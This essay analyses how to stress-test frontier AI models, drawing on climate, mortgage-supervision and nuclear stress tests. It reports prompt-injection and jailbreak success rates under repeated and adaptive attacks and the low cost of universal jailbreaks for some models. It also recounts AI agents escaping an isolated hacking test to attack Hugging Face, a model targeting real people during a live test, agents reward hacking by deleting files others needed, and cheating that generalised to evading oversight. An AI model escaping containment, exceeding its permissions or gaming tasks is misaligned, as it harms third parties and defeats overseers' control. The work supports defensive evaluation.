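In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly isolated test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face. A perfect forecast of what would happen after release would not have included this harm, because the test itself exposed Hugging Face to the agents.

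In the formula for expected harm, a test like this is a condition x with a probability of 1, because the developer creates it on purpose. The developer may also raise f(x) by choosing a highly capable model, giving it a hacking task and switching off some safeguards. It therefore needs to assess the risk of the test before running it, as it would before a release.

Outside testers face the same choice between realism and safety. AISI's simulated test of Astra was safe, but the model may have recognized it as a test. AISI has also carried out 122 runs with live internet access, where a model can target real people. Mythos 5 did so during an AISI test in July.

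Live runs are also too few to establish that a failure is rare. Even 122 runs without an incident would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2.5%. Testers would need 3,000 runs without an incident to lower that upper limit to 0.1%. Attempting that many runs could itself cause harm, because a true failure rate of 0.1% would lead to about three real incidents on average.

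## Which sensitivities matter most?

A developer could vary hundreds of conditions in a stress test but has time for only a few before a release, and some tests are dangerous to run. A condition is worth choosing as a stressor if it strongly affects how often the model fails, varies a lot in real use, and leads to severe failures. The result should also be able to change the release decision.

The formula for expected harm shows how effect, frequency and severity combine. If f₀ and s₀ are the failure rate and average severity under ordinary conditions, a stressor at level x adds this much harm:

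**extra expected harm = p(x) × [f(x) × s(x) − f₀ × s₀]**

Suppose 20% of conversations contain misspelled requests, which raise the failure rate in those conversations from 0.1% to 0.3%, and each failure does $10 of damage. Misspellings then add $4,000 of harm per million conversations. Suppose also that the model's safety classifier is down for 0.1% of conversations. In those conversations, the failure rate rises to 20%, and each failure does $1,000 of damage because worse answers get through. Outages then add about $200,000 of harm per million conversations, fifty times as much as misspellings, although they affect far fewer conversations.

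A stressor can score high on this formula and still not be worth testing. OpenAI had little reason to count how many attempts it took to get past gpt-oss's refusals, since users could train the model to stop refusing. Retraining the model was a better test because a dangerous result could have stopped the release.

### Repeated attempts

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to try to make the agent obey them instead of its user. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often very strong attacks of this kind worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares its results, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, with what would happen if every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success.

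| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some targets are easier than others, as with the hacking puzzles in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds against a particular target, and E means the average over all targets, then for k independent attempts:

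**1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ᵏ**

The left side is the true success rate after k attempts. The right side is the rate a tester would calculate from the average single-attempt success rate, and it is an upper limit on the true rate. The lowest possible rate is 4.7%, which would apply if attacks always succeeded against 4.7% of targets and never against the rest. A developer that knew only the single-attempt figure could conclude that 100 attempts would succeed between 4.7% and 99% of the time, a range too wide to be much help in judging the risk from a persistent attacker.

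In the measured results, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about 29 percentage points. There is no sign of an abrupt change, although one could easily be missed with only three measurements. The early attempts matter most, adding about 3.2 percentage points each between one and ten attempts, compared with about 0.3 each between ten and 100.

Newer models start from a much lower rate. Another Gray Swan benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. According to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so the figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 don't show exactly how much Anthropic's models have improved. But Opus 5's failure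 rate was still ten times higher with 15 attempts than with one, so its single-attempt score would also be a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker.

The number of attempts varies greatly in real use, and a developer can often limit it, for example by suspending accounts that keep making forbidden requests. Suspensions work less well against prompt injection. An attacker who hides instructions on a popular web page gets a new attempt whenever an agent reads the page, and none of those attempts comes from the attacker's own account.

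### Attackers who learn from refusals

People who are refused rarely send the same request again. They might invent a fictional setting, split the request into harmless-looking parts, or start with an innocent topic and escalate. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, compared single requests with whole conversations for 15 closed models from five companies. It used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, which averages to about 2,000 prompts and 97 conversations per model.

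The conversations averaged 4.8 attacking messages. The last column of the table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 4.8 independent messages would succeed if each were as likely to succeed as a single prompt.

| Model | Single prompt | Whole conversation | Estimate from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 62% |
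| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% | 86% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often in conversations as repetition alone would explain, which suggests that adapting to its refusals helped the attackers. For Claude Opus 4.6, repetition seems to explain the whole increase over single prompts. These estimates are rough because the single prompts and the conversations used different attacks.

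Nova Micro is the worst of the five models on single prompts but the third best in conversations. Two other Amazon models did better in conversations too, and one of them, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest rate of all 15 at about 8%. Perhaps weaker models lose track of an elaborate deception. If so, a more capable version could do worse. Whatever the reason, a buyer who chose a model by its single-prompt score could easily choose the wrong one.

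With only about 97 conversations per model, each rate has a margin of error of up to ten points. Small differences between models in the conversation column could therefore be due to chance, but Nova Micro's reversal is far too large to be.

Conley and Chang suggest that developers manually review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which applied to eight of the 15 models. They also suggest holding back a model for review if it gets more than three points worse on the most successful kinds of attack. This second rule is sensible, but a developer would need about 1,400 conversations with each version to detect a three-point change from a rate of around 20%. Conley and Chang conclude that companies need protections outside the model, such as monitoring. Cisco sells such products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the large gaps between the two rates support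 it.

### How much an attack costs

A tester can also fix a failure rate and find how much an attacker must spend to reach it. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this for four models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

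Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, one that worked in every field, cost an estimated $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost an estimated $24. Some of the jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their method would cost more than $14,000.

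The gap between $58 and $14,000 matters because more potential attackers can afford the lower amount. A teenager can spend $58. However, a criminal gang could easily afford $14,000, which is still far less than the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed an attacker would spend on gpt-oss. Both figures measure only the cost of finding an attack with FAR.AI's tools. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers can use it for free.

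Attackers can substitute skill for money. FAR.AI's main figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, jailbreaking expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. A public contest in November 2026 also suggests that attackers differ greatly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that 1,179 of the 4,508 participants got past a model's defences at least once. Those 1,179 people succeeded 157,308 times in total, an average of 133 times each. Some of the others may have barely tried, so the figures may reflect effort as well as skill.

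A developer that hired ten testers at random from such a group would get most of its useful results from two or three of them. If it hired only unsuccessful testers, it might conclude that the model was secure. In an earlier contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI, participants repeatedly got every model to misbehave in every way the contest tested. It is therefore better to ask how skilled an attacker has to be than whether a skilled attacker could succeed.

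### Losing a safeguard

A safeguard such as a classifier may fail because its server goes down, an engineer makes a mistake, or an attacker finds a way around it. To measure how much a model depends on its safeguards, a tester has to run the same attacks with and without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that most developers publish only one of these results and should publish both. Together, the results show whether the safeguards work and what the model could do if they failed.

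Anthropic tested attacks on Claude Opus 5 while the model used a web browser. Without additional safeguards, 3.7% of attacks succeeded, according to thespacelab.tv. With a system that looks for injected instructions and reviews risky actions before they happen, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the tests were otherwise the same and the safeguard had no effect, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would be less than 1%, so the safeguard almost certainly helped. By the rule of three, though, the true attack success rate with the safeguard could still be as high as about 2.3%.

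The developer also needs to know how likely the safeguard is to fail, and whether another would fail at the same time. Two classifiers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but nearly 1% if the same disguise got attacks past both.

Further training can remove a safeguard permanently, as it did with gpt-oss's refusals, so it is probably the most important stressor for an open-weight release. The developer of a closed model controls most of its training, but that training can still cause problems by accident. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models on minor kinds of cheating also made them cheat in situations that involved serious harm and evading oversight. The evidence is tentative, partly because evaluation awareness may have affected the results. But a developer that trains a model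 further after testing it should still repeat at least some of the tests, even if the new training seems harmless.

### Computing budget, task length, tools and agents

Giving a model more computing power per task can make it safer or less safe. When Conley and Chang turned on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model generate lengthy reasoning before it answers, its failure rate in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), reasoning was off by default, and no public benchmark or model card that Conley and Chang reviewed showed this kind of difference. A buyer could therefore see a reassuring result for one setting but use the model in the other.

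The comparison has only two levels, so it doesn't show whether thinking for twice as long again would help. More computing power can also make a dangerous ability easier to use, because it allows extra attempts at tasks such as the hacking puzzles used to test gpt-oss. A developer that tests both refusals and hacking ability with the same small amount of computing power may overestimate the risk from failed refusals and underestimate the risk from hacking.

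Tools mainly affect how severe a failure is. A chatbot that can only write text may give the user a strange answer if it follows an injected instruction, while an agent that can send emails and move files may give the attacker the user's data. The failure rate could be the same in both cases. Developers can often withhold a tool easily, so a test that compares the model with and without the tool has a good chance of affecting the release.

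Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to do something wrong. In the simulated Astra tests, some models ran out of turns while still preparing an attack. Several agents can also do things together that one would not do alone. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before their July attack on Hugging Face. Agents increasingly work for long periods and in groups, but researchers have measured the effects of task length and group work much less well than those of repeated attempts.

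A new group of users differs from the other stressors because it changes p(x) instead of f(x). The developer can account for this by giving the dangerous conditions more weight. It needs new tests only if the new users do things it hasn't tested.

The table applies the four criteria to all nine candidates. The judgements about severity and use are rough, and some would change with the product.

| Stressor | Effect on failures | How it varies in use | Severity of failures | What a bad result could lead to |
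|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Large and well measured | Constantly | Depends on the request | Limits on persistent users |
| Attacker skill | Large | Widely, and tricks spread | High | Stronger safeguards or a delay |
| Computing budget per task | Large, in either direction | Users often choose it | Depends on the task | A different default or a cap |
| Further training | Very large | Freely if the weights are public | High | Keeping the weights private |
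| Tools and permissions | Uncertain | Widely | Raises it sharply | Fewer tools or human approval |
| Task length | Probably large | Widely | Often high for agents | Limits on unsupervised work |
| Interacting agents | Largely unknown | More each year | Potentially very high | Keeping agents apart |
| Loss of a safeguard | Large | Rarely | High | A backup safeguard |
| User population | Changes p(x), not f(x) | With every wider release | Depends on the users | Release in stages |

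Tests of a closed chatbot should probably start with persistent attackers who adapt to refusals, since they are common and have a large effect. Tests of an open-weight model should start with further training. The choice is harder for an agent because the most worrying stressors are the least well measured. Ranking stressors only by published evidence would favour conversations with chatbots, which are easy to test, over the long tasks in which agents could do the most damage.

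### Do the same models come out safest every time?

If the safest model under one stressor were also the safest under every other, a developer could save money by testing just one. Gray Swan's tracker offers a partial check. It went online at the start of December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Three of the newest models have scores on all three of the benchmarks on its front page, where a lower score is better:

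| Model | Chemical weapons jailbreaks | Biological weapons jailbreaks | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Reward hacking means cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

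The models rank in the same order in all three columns. Random rankings would match only once in 36 times, so the agreement is probably not pure luck. But it is weak evidence that one test can substitute for another, because two of the models come from the same company and the chemical and biological tests are very similar. Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark also has only 25 scenarios, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little.

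The order changes for prompt injection. According to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, and attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. In reward hacking, OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, while Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. A company can therefore have models among the best on one benchmark and among the worst on another, although the Google models in this comparison were different ones.

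GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer case because both results concern the same model. It was one of the two strongest models in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, where the user is the attacker. But it did worst of the five models at 15 attempts in the comparison of prompt injection, where the attack comes from something the model reads.

These comparisons are between different hazards, so they don't isolate the effect of a single stressor. A model might refuse to help with nerve gas and still cheat at programming because its developer worked harder on one problem than on the other. Cisco's results are better evidence of a single stressor's effect because the tests mostly varied how the attacker proceeds, and the order did change in those results.

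The number of attempts also complicates comparisons between scores. The tracker's front page gives the chance that a chemical or biological jailbreak works in a single attempt. By the calculation used earlier for Opus 4.5, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 1.4% could mean a success rate anywhere from 1.4% to 76% after 100 independent attempts. Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a developer should compare the models at the number of attempts it expects attackers to make.

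### Why testing one stressor at a time can mislead

Suppose a tester measures how often an agent takes a harmful action, with and without network access, on short tasks and on long ones. With invented numbers, the failure rates are:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Network access | 0.2% | 8% |

A tester who changed one thing at a time would never see the 8% failure rate. Each change alone adds 0.1 percentage points, so she would expect a rate of about 0.3% with both, or 0.4% if she assumed that the effects multiply. The true rate is at least 20 times higher, perhaps because the agent needs both time to find a way out and a network to use once it has found one.

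The Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measures how much of the variation in a result comes from a particular factor. If Y is the failure rate and X is a stressor, the first-order index is:

**S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)**

Var(Y) is the variance of the failure rate, or its average squared distance from the mean. E[Y | X] is the failure rate at a given level of X, averaged over all the other conditions.

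To calculate the index for network access, the tester first gives the four cases equal weight. The mean failure rate is 2.125%, and the variance is 11.51 squared percentage points. The average is 0.15% without network access and 4.1% with it. The variance of these two averages is 3.90, so:

**S = 3.90 / 11.51 ≈ 34%**

Task length has the same index by symmetry. The separate effects of the two factors add up to 68% of the variance. The remaining 32% comes from their interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when they occur together.

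These percentages depend heavily on how often each condition occurs. Equal weights imply that half of all tasks have network access and half are long. If each condition instead applied to 10% of tasks, independently of the other, each factor's index would fall to about 11% and the interaction would explain 78%. A tester who kept only stressors with a high first-order index might then discard both, even though the 1% of tasks that combine them would account for about 40% of all failures.

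The total-effect index avoids this mistake by counting a factor's interactions as well:

**total effect = 1 − Var(E[Y | all factors except X]) / Var(Y)**

It gives each factor 66% when the four cases have equal weight, and 89% when each condition applies to 10% of tasks. But the tester can calculate it only if she has tested the combinations.

Both versions usually assume that the factors are independent, but in real use they often aren't. People who give an agent a long task are probably more likely to give it network access too. If half of long tasks had network access instead of a tenth, the average failure rate would rise from about 0.2% to 0.5%, even if neither long tasks nor network access became more common overall.

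A high sensitivity index doesn't mean that a stressor is dangerous. If a model's failure rate moved only between 0.001% and 0.002%, one factor could explain all of the variance and still not matter to the release. The developer should also check the failure rates in the worst combinations of stressors. The simulated Astra tests included one such combination, a difficult task with apparent internet access, but they couldn't be used to determine how much each condition contributed.

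### Choosing stressors before the main test

Climate researchers have also tended to test the conditions that are easiest to vary. A top-down study starts from climate projections and estimates their effects on, say, a reservoir. A bottom-up study starts from the reservoir and varies the climate to find out when it fails, much like a stress test. *Limitations and best practice for bottom-up climate risk assessments* (Culley, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published bottom-up studies. Most varied only average annual conditions and the pattern of the seasons, and did not consider other changes such as extreme rainfall. Most also did not justify their choice.

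Culley and colleagues think it unlikely that so many different systems are all most sensitive to changes in the average climate. This judgement is reasonable, since a farm can survive a slightly drier decade but lose its crop in one storm. They use an agricultural example to show how a study that focuses on averages can misrepresent the risk, which could lead people to adapt in the wrong way.

Single prompts have a similar place in AI testing. They are easy to run and compare, and Conley and Chang point out that widely used safety benchmarks report one success rate based on them. But models may be more sensitive to other conditions, as they usually were in Cisco's tests.

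Culley and colleagues recommend a preliminary sensitivity analysis to find out which stressors affect the system most. Researchers would then run the full assessment with those stressors and compare the results with top-down projections to check whether they had missed an important one. A developer could use scenario forecasts in place of the projections. If forecasters keep describing thefts by groups of cooperating agents but the tests never involve more than one agent, the list of stressors is probably incomplete.

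A preliminary analysis has to keep the number of runs small. The table of candidates contains eight stressors, not counting the user population. With two levels of each, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and running each 1,000 times would require 256,000 runs. Engineers often use a fractional design, which tests a chosen subset of the combinations. Sixteen combinations are enough to estimate the separate effect of all eight stressors without confusing it with the effect of any pair. They can also reveal that some pair interacts strongly, but only narrow it down to a group of four pairs, which the developer would then have to test individually. The method assumes that interactions among three or more stressors are small, so it could miss an accident that occurs only when three stressors combine.

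### What happened when nobody updated the test

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies created by the US government to support home lending, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt by mid-2008. Their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade developing the stress test it used to decide how much capital they needed. When the test came into use in 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company that met its standard had practically no risk of insolvency.

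Both companies passed comfortably for 24 quarters in a row. In September 2008, the government judged them insolvent and took control, and their rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen later reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75% of the companies' business.

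OFHEO estimated its model from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997. It never re-estimated the model or added new variables while the test was in force, although lenders changed how they approved loans. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the same model every quarter with recent data, its predicted defaults began to rise substantially in 2005. When they also added variables such as borrowers' credit scores, they found that the model would have revealed a capital shortage about a year before the government stepped in.

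The stressor was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, but they fell by 18%. In its scenario, prices rose for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default. With the updated model and the actual price fall, the companies' weakness would have been apparent at the end of 2006, almost two years before they failed.

That last result relies on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 could have known how far prices would fall. Frame and colleagues don't treat the mild scenario as proof that the test was badly designed, since a test harsh enough to prevent every possible failure might cost more than it was worth. The outdated model is harder to excuse, because new mortgage data kept arriving and OFHEO didn't use it.

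One reason may have been that the law required OFHEO to publish the whole test, including every scenario and parameter, which made changes cumbersome. AI developers face a different problem with published tests, because the questions can end up in a model's training data. Gray Swan therefore keeps its benchmark questions private and collects new attacks from its public contests, which it can use to keep its tests current. However, outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes.

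A fixed list of attacks could go out of date much faster than a mortgage model. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warns that attackers now use long passages resembling computer code, which AI models treat as genuine instructions. An AI model could keep passing a test made from last year's attacks while becoming easier to break with newer ones.

OFHEO also tested only the mortgages that the companies already had. It therefore left out the loans issued in 2007 and 2008, which did much of the damage, until the companies had taken them on. The supervisors had considered including future business in the 1990s but decided that guessing its size and riskiness wasn't worth the effort. An AI developer makes the same choice if it tests a model only with the tools available on release day. If customers later connect the model to their payment systems, the original safety margin no longer applies,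 and the developer has to test the model with payment tools before it can set a new one.

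## What do dams and nuclear plants teach, and where does the comparison fail?

The supervisors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have used new mortgage data every quarter, but a dam's designer has to choose its height once, and the dam then has to handle the river's flow for decades. In *Decision-scaling for Robust Planning and Policy under Climate Uncertainty*, Brown explains why planners increasingly don't start by asking climate scientists how much water the river will carry and building for that amount.

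Global climate models are coarse, so planners have to convert the results to the scale of a river. The conversion takes so much computing that they typically use only a few projections. These can disagree so widely that a plan suited to one would be wrong for another, and nobody will know for decades which was right. Even all the projections together don't cover every possible climate, so a dam could perform well under each and still fail in a drought that none of them includes.

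### Decision scaling

In Brown's method, called decision scaling, the planners first agree with the people affected on what the dam is for and how much loss would be unacceptable. An analyst then varies the rainfall and temperature in a model of the river, over a range wide enough to include unlikely climates, and records the conditions under which the dam stops performing acceptably. They consult the projections only at the end, to judge how likely those conditions are.

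Suppose that a river loses 2% of its flow for every 1% drop in rainfall and another 3% for every degree of warming. A dam's electricity output falls in proportion to the flow, and its owner can't tolerate a loss of 20%. With these invented figures, the dam fails when:

**2 × (percentage of rain lost) + 3 × (degrees of warming) ≥ 20**

With two degrees of warming, the dam fails once rainfall drops by 7%, and with four degrees, a 4% drop is enough. The analyst can find these thresholds without deciding which climate model to believe. If the dam fails under 3 of 38 projections and the planners trust all 38 equally, the chance of failure is about 8%. If it fails under no plausible climate, the planners can stop there without working out which projection is right. They can also compare designs and look for one that performs acceptably in most climates, which is the aim of robust decision making.

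Brown describes how analysts working for the World Bank used the method to assess a large programme of water projects in the Niger River basin in West Africa. In May 2010, representatives of the countries involved met in Ouagadougou to decide how much loss they could accept. They agreed that a fall of 20% or more from expected performance would be unacceptable. They chose a percentage because absolute targets, such as a number of hectares of irrigated land, meant little to them.

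The analysts took about 30 years of river records and varied the average flow from 10% above the historical level to 30% below it. Hydroelectricity and the other measures of performance changed almost linearly with the flow. They then applied 38 climate projections, which commonly showed a warmer basin with slightly more rain. For most measures, the most likely result was a loss of less than 20%. Ghile, Taner and colleagues (2014), in *Bottom-up climate risk assessment of infrastructure investment in the Niger River Basin*, similarly report low to moderate risks for most measures. The highest risk was to environmental flows, the water that must stay in the river to sustain its natural habitats.

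Testing the river first also made the forecasting easier. The analysts found that average rainfall and temperature across the whole basin were enough to predict the flow, so they could use climate models at the large scale where the models are most reliable, without converting their output to a local scale. But they changed only the averages and kept the historical pattern of wet and dry years, a practice Culley and colleagues criticized in other studies. The results are therefore of little use for judging how the projects would cope with longer droughts.

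The same approach can check a safety margin that already exists. The UK government had told engineers to allow for a 20% increase in peak river flows because of climate change. Prudhomme, Wilby and colleagues (2010), in *Scenario-neutral approach to climate change impact studies*, worked out how peak flows in two contrasting river catchments would respond to a range of climates. They then estimated how many projections the allowance failed to cover:

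**share not covered = projections in which peak flow rises by more than 20% ÷ all projections**

The allowance covered most of the sampled projections for the 2080s, but some regional ones exceeded it. When new climate models appear, an engineer can recount how many projections the allowance covers without repeating the analysis of the river. The Environment Agency's *Climate change and fluvial flood peaks* describes later British projections that build on a sensitivity framework of this kind.

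The share of projections isn't quite a probability, though. Climate models often share code, so 38 projections provide less evidence than 38 independent ones would. Even if they were a random sample of possible futures and none showed a failure, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 8% for the chance of failure. The stress test is uncertain too, because analysts can generate its altered weather in several ways. Keller, Rössler and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of scenario‐neutral approaches for estimation of climate change impacts*, point out that it is unclear whether these methods lead to comparable estimates of flooding.

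### The European nuclear stress tests

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three of them melted down. Two weeks later, EU leaders called for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the Union. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators that developed the method, describes the resulting stress tests as targeted reassessments of the plants' safety margins.

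Fifteen EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine took part in the nuclear stress tests. Operators assessed their own plants, and national regulators checked the assessments. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries then examined the regulators' reports and sent over 2,000 written questions, according to the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012).

Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand hazards up to a stated severity, which they call the design basis. The European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012) reports that almost all the countries used at least the earthquake and flood expected once in 10,000 years. The chance of at least one such flood during T years is:

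**1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^T**

If a plant is protected against a flood expected once in 10,000 years, the chance of a worse flood over 40 years is 0.4%. The existing design at Tihange in Belgium protected the plant only against a flood expected once in 400 years, so the chance of a worse one over 40 years was about 9.5%. Belgium was already planning to raise the standard there to 10,000 years.

The stress tests required operators to look beyond the design basis. For floods, they were supposed to raise the assumed water level in steps until they found a cliff edge, such as the level at which water starts to pour into the plant. World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* gives another example, the moment when the back-up batteries run out and a complete blackout becomes inevitable.

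When they assessed a loss of power or cooling, operators ignored what might have caused it. WENRA's *“Stress tests” specifications*, drafted by an association of western European nuclear regulators, told them to assume that a plant's lines of defence fail one after another, however unlikely that is. An operator would suppose that the external grid fails, then that the diesel generators fail too, and work out how long the staff have before the reactor core overheats. The Commission's summary gives these times:

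| What the plant has lost | Time available |
|---|---|
| All alternating-current power, in most reactor designs | About 1 to 10 hours until the core heats up |
| All alternating-current power, in two reactors each at Olkiluoto (Finland) and Forsmark (Sweden) | 30 to 40 minutes, on cautious assumptions |
| The main source of cooling water, with power still on | Typically at least 72 hours of cooling |

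The times for a loss of power assume that nobody takes countermeasures. If the staff need two hours to connect a mobile generator, eight hours is enough time but 35 minutes is not. All the plants either had mobile equipment or had made good progress towards acquiring it.

The assessment of natural hazards went less well. Most countries claimed their plants had a margin beyond the design basis but gave no figures a reviewer could check. Very few identified cliff edges the way ENSREG had asked, and the Peer Review Board thought the short timetable might be the reason. Loss of power may also have been easier to assess, since an operator can work out how long a battery will last without knowing how an earthquake would shake the building.

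European officials wanted probabilistic analysis as well as these tests. The Board advised regulators to add it because natural hazards are so uncertain. The European Commission called it essential for setting priorities, but warned against using a low estimate of risk to exclude a scenario from accident planning, especially if the consequences would be very severe.

### What the nuclear tests left out

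The EU's nuclear stress tests covered natural hazards, the loss of power or cooling, and the management of severe accidents, all of which had mattered at Fukushima. They did not treat ageing or faulty design as separate topics. Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament, objected that tests under the draft specification would reveal almost nothing about other events that could lead to the same failures. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) pointed out that most European reactors were old and had decades-old designs. It called for the tests to cover several faults at once, including faults that disable several systems together.

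The criticism is partly right. Suppose a worn cable cuts the power to a plant's pumps. The tests cover the consequences, because operators had to assume a loss of power whatever the cause, but they don't reveal how worn the cable is. If an old pipe bursts where the emergency pumps can't replace the lost water, the core could overheat even though the plant still has power and a lake for cooling. The tests could easily miss that. But all 17 countries also review their plants at least every ten years, and those reviews are a more natural place to look for worn parts.

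AISI left a similar gap when it based its supply-chain test of AI models on past incidents.

### Dams last for decades and most models for months

A frontier model differs from a dam or a reactor in at least five ways that affect how a developer should use tests and forecasts. Only one of these, the difference between attackers and natural hazards, comes from a published comparison, which is about nuclear plants. The other four, and all the consequences for AI, are inferences.

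A forecast for a frontier AI model doesn't have to stay accurate for as long as one for a dam or nuclear plant. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within a few months of each other, so a forecast for GPT-5.2 had little time to go out of date. The developer also finds out much sooner whether the forecast was wrong. A dam goes through one flood season a year, while a popular model may have 100 million conversations a day, enough to expose a bad forecast of a common failure almost immediately.

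This weakens the water planners' main reason for distrusting forecasts but doesn't eliminate it, because AI may change more in six months than a river does in 30 years. Most forecasts of when AI would match the best virologists, for example, proved wrong within months.

Short model lifetimes also reverse an advantage of decision scaling. Prudhomme and colleagues could keep their analysis of a river and replace the climate projections, because the river changes slowly. An AI developer has to measure a new response curve for each model, but it may be able to reuse parts of its forecast, such as the number of people who try to jailbreak its models each month. If a test is too expensive to repeat with every release, the developer will soon be relying on results for a model it no longer sells.

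None of this applies to open weights, which the developer can't recall. People may still be using them in 20 years, and the developer can't fix them the way an engineer can strengthen a weak dam or lower the water behind it. Any forecast of who will have the weights by then and what they will do with them would be close to guesswork. A developer that wants to release weights should therefore rely mainly on tests that go well beyond present conditions, although even these can't include tools that nobody has invented yet. OpenAI attempted such a test when it retrained gpt-oss.

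### Rivers don't look for weak points

When attackers learn that a model fails under some unusual condition, they will try to create that condition, whereas discovering that a dam would fail in a drought doesn't make the drought more likely.

In *Developing stress tests to improve the resilience of critical infrastructures*, Galbusera, Giannopoulos and Ward (2014) compare the nuclear safety tests with a separate European review of security threats. They argue that analysts can't quantify a security threat as they can an earthquake. Analysts can still estimate the damage from an attack, but only by assuming that it succeeds. They conclude that the security review was "not really a stress test" in the strict sense.

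A small example shows why this matters for AI. Suppose a model encounters ten kinds of situation equally often. It fails 40% of the time in one of them and 0.1% of the time in each of the other nine:

**average failure rate = (40% + 9 × 0.1%) / 10 ≈ 4.1%**

If the situations arose by chance, as weather does, 4.1% would be the right failure rate to use. But attackers who have found the weak situation can produce it whenever they like, so against them the model fails 40% of the time.

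The last step of decision scaling therefore doesn't work for attackers. A developer can't take the conditions in which its model fails and look up how often they occurred in the past. It should assume that attackers will reach the worst condition they can create, and use tests to find out what that is. The developer still needs to forecast how many people will attack, how much skill and money they will have, and how quickly a successful method will spread.

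Publishing test results is also riskier for AI developers than for dam planners. Announcing the rainfall at which a dam fails doesn't make rain more likely, but publishing the wording that defeats a model's safeguards helps attackers defeat them. ENSREG, the European nuclear regulators' group, had a similar concern. The Stress Test Peer Review Board notes that the group encouraged operators to publish their reports unless doing so would jeopardize other interests, such as security.

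Ordinary people also adapt. They may build houses below a dam because they trust it, which increases the damage if it fails. Similarly, users may stop checking an AI agent's work after a month without mistakes. This kind of adaptation is probably slow enough that a developer can track it after release and correct its forecast.

### Engineers can calculate where a plant will fail

Engineers can calculate whether the core of a reactor at Forsmark would heat up in half an hour after losing power, because they know how much heat the fuel gives off and how much water surrounds it. Nobody had to cut off the power to a working reactor to find out. Engineers have no comparable way to calculate how many messages it takes before a chatbot stops refusing a dangerous request.

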